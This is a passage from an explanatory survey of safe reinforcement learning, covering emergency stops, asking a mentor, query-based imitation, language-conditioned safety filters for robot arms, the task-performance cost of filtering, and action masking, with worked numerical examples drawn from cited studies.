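If no action passes the safety filter in the next state, MASE uses an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the agent to the start. The agent receives a penalty for the action that led to that state, equal to a constant c divided by the smallest margin among the available actions. With c at 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and a margin of 0.05 gives a penalty of 20. The penalty is small when the stop was mostly due to uncertainty in the safety estimates and large when the estimates indicated danger with fairly high certainty. The program also corrects stored penalties as the estimates improve.

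Wachi and colleagues compared MASE with an earlier algorithm, SNO-MDP, on 100 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids. Like SafeMDP, SNO-MDP assumes a smooth safety function and known, deterministic moves. When the safety limit was fixed, neither algorithm ever exceeded it, and both earned the same reward. When the limit changed over time, SNO-MDP exceeded it at least once in 87 episodes, while MASE never did and earned about 2.4 times as much reward. SNO-MDP's failures were predictable because it wasn't designed for changing limits, but they show that a correct map of safe cells can become dangerous to follow when the definition of safety changes.

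MASE depends heavily on the emergency stop. In two simulated robot tasks, it used the stop in 154 and 397 of 500 episodes, including 24 and 46 of the last 100. The proof assumes that the stop works instantly from every state, so it effectively assumes that there are no dead ends. Someone would have to be able to lift the agent off the lava path after its first step. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that such rescues may be too expensive in hazardous or remote places, and they leave teaching the agent to return without help for future work.

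### Asking a mentor

An agent can also ask for help from someone who knows what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that an agent that learns only from its own trials cannot hope to avoid catastrophe, since any untried action could be wonderful or disastrous.

In this model, the agent receives a description of its situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never learns this probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's own.

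The usual goal in learning theory is for the average loss per step to approach zero, but that isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, and 100 of them each carry a 5% risk of catastrophe. Its average risk per step is 0.05%, but its chance of surviving all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero, as well as the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help.

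They assume that the agent can transfer advice between similar situations. Taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. This resembles SafeMDP's assumption, but the agent doesn't need to measure safety, know L or know where its actions lead. However, the description of the situation must include everything that affects safety. In Fiorino's grid, pausing in the same cell is safe at one step and fatal at the next, so advice based on the cell alone could kill the agent. Basing the advice on the trap's place in its nine-step cycle as well would avoid this.

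The first result is that, despite this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's behaviour may be too complicated to learn from a limited number of questions.

The second result is positive but adds the condition that the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory, where mistakes are harmless. One version allows an adversary to choose every situation. Another allows a broader range of policies but requires some randomness in the situations, so that the adversary can't choose them exactly. Under either version, the algorithm's total regret approaches zero as the run gets longer, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks for help, though the total number of questions may keep growing.

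*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to MDPs with infinitely many states, where an action can permanently change what the agent can do later. The agent's regret and its number of questions again grow more slowly than the number of steps, without any resets. These results describe long-run behavior, so a designer can't use them to predict how many questions a particular robot will need in its first week. The mentor must also be available immediately and good enough to copy, since the agent's safety approaches the mentor's.

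### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues give a more concrete rule for when to ask. Their program imitates a demonstrator and pursues no reward of its own. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it observes the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
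2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
3. It takes each action with that probability.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two plausible models remain. In a familiar cell, one gives "left", "right" and "up" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The lowest values for each action are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9, so the program asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. In an unfamiliar cell, one model gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The lowest values are now 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.2, so the program asks with a probability of 0.8. The disagreement between the models shows that the cell is unfamiliar, which a single network's probabilities can't reliably show. If any plausible model gives an action a probability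 of zero, the program takes that action only when the demonstrator chooses it.

This rule keeps the program close to the demonstrator. Let D(a) be the demonstrator's probability of taking action a, and let θ be the probability of asking. As long as the true model is among those kept, the lowest value for a can't exceed D(a). The total chance of the action, including the times when the demonstrator chooses it, is therefore at most

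D(a) + θ × D(a) = (1 + θ) × D(a)

No action is more than twice as likely under the program as under the demonstrator, and this factor approaches one as the program stops making queries. With a filter that allows any action the demonstrator takes at least 15% of the time, an agent can take an action up to 6.7 times as often as the demonstrator.

Even a factor slightly above one compounds over a long run. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over a whole run, an event becomes arbitrarily unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator. Their bound declines extremely slowly, though. With four actions, a prior weight of 0.01 on the true model, α at 0.001 and a run of 100 steps, the bound is below 1 only for events with a probability of less than about 10^−199,000 under the demonstrator. It is more useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because the imitator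 never causes them either, as long as it keeps the true model.

The limit on questions is loose as well:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × α^−3 × (24 / w + 12)

Here w is the prior weight of the true model. The sum is finite, so the program must ask less and less often. With the same numbers, however, the limit on questions is about 10^13, so the program could ask at every step for nearly ten trillion steps. The probability that the program always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α / w, or 90% here. Reducing α to 0.0001 raises this minimum to 99% but makes the limit on questions a thousand times larger.

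In practice the program asked far less often. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The program had about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. No client made a request on roughly five-eighths of the steps, so the program asked on about 4% of requests.

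The simulation met the main assumption by design, since the true model was on the list. Cohen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real person. The program acts without asking when the models' predictions agree, even if they are all wrong about a new situation.

### Training on more varied situations

A designer can also try to cover more situations in the training data. The classifier that Entezami and colleagues reused on new grids worked partly because its inputs didn't depend on the agent's position. Robots that work from camera images can't rely on such inputs, so researchers vary the training data instead.

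One way to cover more situations is to train the filter on actions from several sources. The filter in *FAITH* (2026) learns from a mixture of recorded and random proposals, so its training includes actions that the current policy would rarely propose. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that a filter for a robot arm produced erratic actions and more safety violations when it was trained without a mixture of trajectories from two policies.

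*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter whose safety rule a designer can change without training a new filter. The filter receives camera images, the robot's position and a written rule such as "avoid the milk box". A large model that other researchers had trained on images, text and robot data converts these inputs into a list of numbers. A safety critic then scores the proposed action. If the score is too low, the filter looks for a similar action that passes.

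In simulation, a robot arm had to move a block or wipe a surface while avoiding certain objects. Without a filter, it hit a forbidden object in 76% of the moving episodes and 84% of the wiping episodes. With the filter, the rates were 46% and 72%. When the filter received the exact positions of all objects instead of images, the rates were still 46% and 48%, so poor vision explains only part of the failures.

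Tabbara and colleagues then tested the filter on objects missing from its training data: a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. Each scene contained two objects, and the rule named one of them. The controller steered the robot towards the named object in the first run and towards the other object in the second. A good filter would stop the robot only in the first run.

| Task | Objects | Hit the named object | Reached the other object |
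|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

In the first task, the robot was 48 percentage points more likely to touch the permitted object than the forbidden one when the objects were familiar. With new objects the difference was only 8 points, so the filter hardly distinguished between them. In the wiping task the difference changed little, from 18 to 14 points, but the robot hit both kinds of object more often because the filter intervened less.

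A third task, stacking coloured blocks in a given order, went better. With three blocks, the robot picked them up in the right order in 80% of episodes with familiar colours and 82% with new ones, but in only 72% when the shapes were new as well. With four blocks, the success rate fell from 64% with familiar colours to 44% with new ones. These objects were also new only to the filter, since the large model behind it had probably been trained on similar ones. The results are good evidence that broad training can help with small variations, but they don't suggest that such a filter is reliable enough for settings where a single collision would be unacceptable.

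Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose models could label the training data for such filters. They showed eleven models that process images and text 250 images of failures and 250 without, and asked whether the robot had broken a written rule. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the images without a failure but only 56.4% of the failures. GPT-5.5 was next, with 91.2% and 52.8%. Two other models labelled every image as safe. More recent models may do better, but a filter trained on Gemini's labels would have learned from data in which more than 40% of failures were labelled safe.

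## What filtering costs in task performance

Suppose the agent at the lava fork receives 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The long route takes six steps and always succeeds, so it returns 10 − 6 = 4. On the short route the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.815, which is worth 8.15 on average. Some agents fall in before the fourth step, so the average number of steps is

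1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.857 ≈ 3.71

and the average return is 8.15 − 3.71 = 4.44. A filter that removes the 18.5% chance of falling into the lava therefore costs 0.44 per trip.

Every policy that avoids the lava has this lower return, with or without a filter. The size of the reduction also depends on how the designer penalizes the loss of an agent. In this example, a destroyed agent loses only the reward it would have earned at the goal. If the designer subtracted another 2.4 points for each destroyed agent, the long route would have the higher return and the filter would not reduce the return.

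A filter can also cause losses that aren't necessary for safety. If it wrongly blocks a cell on the long route and forces a detour of two more steps, the return drops from 4 to 2. And if the agent learns more slowly with a filter, it earns less during training even if its final policy is just as good. Researchers disagree about whether filters have to cause these additional losses. Comparing only the final return with and without a filter can't settle the question, because it doesn't separate these losses from the ones that are necessary for safety.

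### A filter that blocks only what it must

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter reduces an agent's performance no more than the safety requirement itself does. The paper calls it a misconception that filtering must limit what an agent can achieve.

Their definition of safety requires certainty. The safe set contains every state from which the agent can avoid harm forever with probability one, and an action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in that set. A "perfect" filter meets two conditions:

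- Whatever the agent proposes, the filter carries out a safe action.
- If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. The highest value an agent can achieve behind the filter satisfies

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × average V(s′)

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For an agent without a filter that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

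V(s) = the largest value, over safe actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × average V(s′)

The right-hand sides are equal because the filter in the first equation leaves every safe action unchanged and never carries out an unsafe one. Each equation has exactly one solution, so the best achievable value is the same in both cases. An algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy with the filter has therefore found a nearly optimal safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place.

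The theorem has these main assumptions:

- The safe set isn't empty, and every episode starts in it.
- The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.
- The learning algorithm converges in ordinary environments of this kind, and the conditions it needs, such as trying actions often enough, still hold behind the filter.

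The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of a perfect filter, which by definition never blocks a safe action. It shows that filtering itself doesn't reduce performance any further, but it doesn't establish how much an imperfect filter would reduce it. At the lava fork, an agent behind a perfect filter would learn to earn 4, the best safe return, and would still give up the 0.44.

The theorem also applies only where the designer accepts no risk at all. If every route to the goal has some slippery ground beside lava, the safe set may exclude all of them. For risk caps between zero and one, Heck and colleagues proved that in some environments every shield that guarantees the cap interferes with some acceptable policy. Finally, the theorem covers the policy an agent eventually learns but not how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave for future work.

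### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In the "goal" task, the car must drive to a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the "circle" task, it gets more reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle, but must not cross the surrounding wall.

Both filters had a learned fallback policy. One filter used only a learned safety score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a safe stop. Since a stopped car stays safe in these tasks, the second filter didn't need a learned score.

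The researchers trained each agent five times. The agent whose filter simulated ahead had no violations in either task. The agent whose filter used only the learned score had some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered agents. One was a standard learner whose episodes ended after a violation, and the other used a cost budget.

In both tasks, the filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agents. On "circle", the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that unfiltered agents often hit the wall when driving fast, while the filtered agent spent those steps practising useful driving.

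These results show that even an imperfect filter can help an agent learn. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent can match the best safe policy. The best safe return in these tasks is unknown, so the tests can't show whether agents with filters fall short of it. A small grid would allow that comparison.

The filters also needed their own training. The fallback policy trained for two million steps in the simulator, while the agents in the main comparison trained for 100,000 steps on "goal" and 150,000 on "circle". The violation counts cover only the later training. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the learned score and kept those with the best combination of return and safety. Choosing thresholds this way on a real system would risk the violations the filter is meant to prevent.

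### When the filter blocks too much

Krasowski and colleagues note that even a filter with a correct model may fail to prove that some safe actions are safe. If it approves only one or a few actions in each state, the agent can't compare enough alternatives to learn properly.

Learned filters introduce their own errors, which can persist. Pessimistic shields may keep the agent out of safe areas, and the Safety Transformer never reassesses the actions it blocks. Caution can also eliminate most of the reward, as the longest horizons did in "gravity".

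A wrongly blocked cell doesn't worsen the final policy if the best safe route doesn't use it. Fiorino's agent found the optimal 8-step route with a learned filter. A filter's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers task performance. One wrongly blocked cell in a narrow passage that every good route has to use can lower performance more than fifty wrongly blocked cells in a corner.

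Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2025) examined how much reward an agent loses under a fixed shield in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robot drove to a series of goals among randomly placed obstacles. The fixed shield predicted the robot's motion several steps ahead and adjusted any action that would bring it too close to an obstacle. The shield worked well in the easiest environment, which had five pillars. In two harder environments with more pillars and L-shaped walls, it still prevented every collision, but its agent reached fewer goals than any other agent. An agent with no protection reached the most goals but had many collisions.

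Their alternative adds a second learning agent, the supervisor, which adjusts the shield as the robot moves. The supervisor controls how strongly the shield avoids each nearby obstacle and how closely the shield follows the first agent's proposals. The supervisor receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. It also receives a small penalty for overriding the first agent, and this penalty grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle.

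With this shield, the robot reached more goals than with the fixed one and had close to zero collisions. The supervisor didn't know where the goals were. When Dawood and colleagues told it and rewarded it for reaching them, collisions increased.

The comparison suggests that much of the fixed shield's loss came from its design rather than from safety. However, the new shield drops the fixed minimum distance and instead weighs closeness to an obstacle against other penalties. The supervisor also learned partly from collisions, and the researchers copied each one several times in its training data to make it learn faster. The main measure, goals reached per collision, suits a robot that can survive a bump but would be a poor choice for an agent beside lava. The study also used only three training runs per method.

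### Why safety can increase exploration

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, found that requiring safety greatly reduced task performance but also had a clear benefit. They call a policy safe if the agent, when recalled at any time, could still get home with at least a chosen probability δ. This restricts whole policies instead of filtering single actions, but how much safety reduces performance is a question for both methods.

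In a simulation, a rover explored a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter places it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured by the drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| Required probability of getting home (δ) | Drop in entropy |
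|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Lowering the requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn almost five times as much. Yet the rover with no requirement learned less than half as much as the most cautious one, because it soon got stuck in a crater. These figures come from a single map, but Moldovan and Abbeel also tested randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 cells. Each cell had a height from 1 to 5, and the agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Here too, agents with a safety requirement uncovered a larger share of the map than agents without one.

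Standard exploration methods assume that the environment is "ergodic", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the agent can head for the nearest unknown area without checking that it can return. In a grid with pits, an agent that does this stops exploring once it falls into one. The safety requirement rules out some cells, but it gives the agent time to explore the rest.

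The benefit depends on the agent being unable to restart after a fall. In a simulator that returns a stuck agent to the start, a fall wastes only the rest of one episode. Filtering should therefore help exploration most on real systems, although many tests of filters use simulators with resets.

The benefit also depends on a good safety estimate. When the researchers based the requirement on average transition probabilities and ignored their uncertainty, the rover did as badly as with no requirement, even with δ at 0.98. Their better estimate was sometimes too cautious. In one grid, it put the chance of getting stranded at twice the true 20%.

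Some of this caution was temporary. In another grid, the method first blocked a move because it had found no way back, then allowed it after the agent had seen more of the map. The agent could see the heights of neighbouring cells, so it could learn about a blocked cell without entering it. An agent that learns about actions only by taking them cannot correct a filter this way.

### What the learner is told

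A designer whose filter replaces actions has to decide what the agent learns from each replacement. Krasowski and colleagues list four options:

- Record the proposed action with the reward that followed.
- Do the same, but subtract a penalty because the filter had to step in.
- Record the action the filter carried out, with its reward.
- Record both the penalised proposal and the action carried out.

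*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes the underlying choice as whether to treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Recording the proposed action treats it as part of the environment. Crediting "up" for the result of "right" is then correct, because with the filter in place, proposing "up" moves the agent right. Oh and colleagues' theorem relies on this view.

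When an agent learns values for the actions it proposes, those values are accurate only while the filter is in place. Suppose that in one cell "up" leads into lava, the filter always replaces it with "right", and moving right has a value of 3. Proposing "up" also has a value of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer "right". If it proposes each action half the time and someone removes the filter, it walks into the lava on half of its visits to that cell.

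In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a simulated drone to measure this reliance. The drone had to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so following it exactly was unsafe. Some agents trained without a filter, in one case with a small penalty for violations. Others trained with a filter and a penalty of α times the squared size of each correction. The table shows the return after training, out of a maximum of 250.

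| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With α at 1, the agent had the best filtered return but could hardly fly without the filter. With α at 10, it earned the same return with or without the filter, but its filtered return was about three points lower than with α at 1. With α at 100, the agent avoided triggering the filter so strongly that its return fell further. A penalty also trains the agent to avoid actions that the filter wrongly rejects. Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless found that adding a penalty improved performance in their tests.

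In the table, the best return was 229.0 without a filter and 214.1 with one, so staying within the limits lowered it by about 15 points. Agents given the filter only after training scored another 6 to 14 points below the best agent trained with it. An agent trained without the filter may keep proposing the same forbidden action, and the repeated overrides make its movements jerky. Returns varied between runs and starting points, with standard deviations of about 14 to 17 when the filter was on, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

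Agents trained with the filter and started from safe states needed 2.5 times fewer steps than the standard agent to pass a return of 200. But with all the safety measures, each step took about five times as long to compute, which implies about twice the total computing time. The saving in steps would matter more on a real drone, where flying takes longer than computing and crashes are expensive.

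### Learning under a mask

If a filter removes actions before the agent chooses, there is no question of which action to record, but the learning update still has to account for the removal. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe the usual masking method, which replaces an action's raw score with a large negative number, such as −10^8, before the softmax. This has the same effect as dividing the remaining probabilities by their total.

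In their example, four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. Masking the third action raises each of the others to 0.33. Suppose the agent then takes the first action and receives a return of 1. The table shows the update to each score before it is multiplied by the learning rate.

| Where the program applies the mask | First action | Second | Third (masked) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
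| To the choice and the update | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| To the choice only | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the first row is the correct update for the masked policy. The second row lowers the masked action's score as if the agent had been free to take it. In their tests on a simple strategy game, both versions learned the task, but on the largest map the correct one needed 18% of the training time to solve it and the incorrect one needed 49%. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) also found that the correct version performed better in the full game.

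Q-learning needs a similar change. Its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues explain that this has to be the best permitted action. Otherwise, a blocked action can distort the values around it. Suppose every untried action starts with an optimistic value of 10, and the best permitted action beside the lava is worth 3. The filter blocks the step into the lava, so the value of that step stays at 10. If updates include it, the cells beside the lava will always look attractive.

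A mask can greatly improve performance when used correctly. In the strategy game, masked agents earned an average return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that were instead penalized for invalid actions earned at most 1 on the three larger maps. The masked actions were pointless rather than dangerous, but the method is the same.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In a dungeon game, "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask tries it in corridors, gains nothing and learns to avoid it. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, "descend" also becomes less likely on staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of choosing "descend" on those staircases is at most e^(−K) / n, where n is the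 number of actions and K grows with each update. With four actions and K at 5, it is at most about 0.0017.

An agent that learns to avoid jumping after falling into many pits may not jump even where jumping is the only way forward. A mask prevents this by blocking the jump only at the pits, without lowering the jump's score elsewhere.

### Whether the filter stays on

The zero in the table of updates also explains why removing a mask is risky. The masked action's score doesn't change during training, so the agent never learns that the action is bad. Suppose all four scores start at 1, and the third action is masked. After training, the first action's score is 6, the other two permitted actions' scores are −1.5, and the third's is still 1. Without the mask, the agent takes the third action with a probability of about 0.7%. If that action is fatal, an agent that visits this state 100 times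 has a 49% chance of taking it at least once.

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. Zabounidis and colleagues also found that the performance of ordinary masked agents collapsed without the mask. They trained the network to predict valid actions as well as choose among them, then used these predictions as the mask after training. This agent scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask. That 2% loss is small in a game, but the average score doesn't show whether the errors involve harmless actions or fatal ones, so a learned mask needs the same scrutiny as any other learned filter.

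Agents don't always depend on the filter this heavily. Fiorino's insulin agent kept glucose in the safe range almost all the time after the filter was removed. But the drone agents of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues all violated their limits without the filter, including the one whose return stayed at 210.7. So a good return without the filter is not enough reason to remove it. The theorem of Oh and colleagues guarantees safety and the best safe return only if the filter used in training stays on afterwards.
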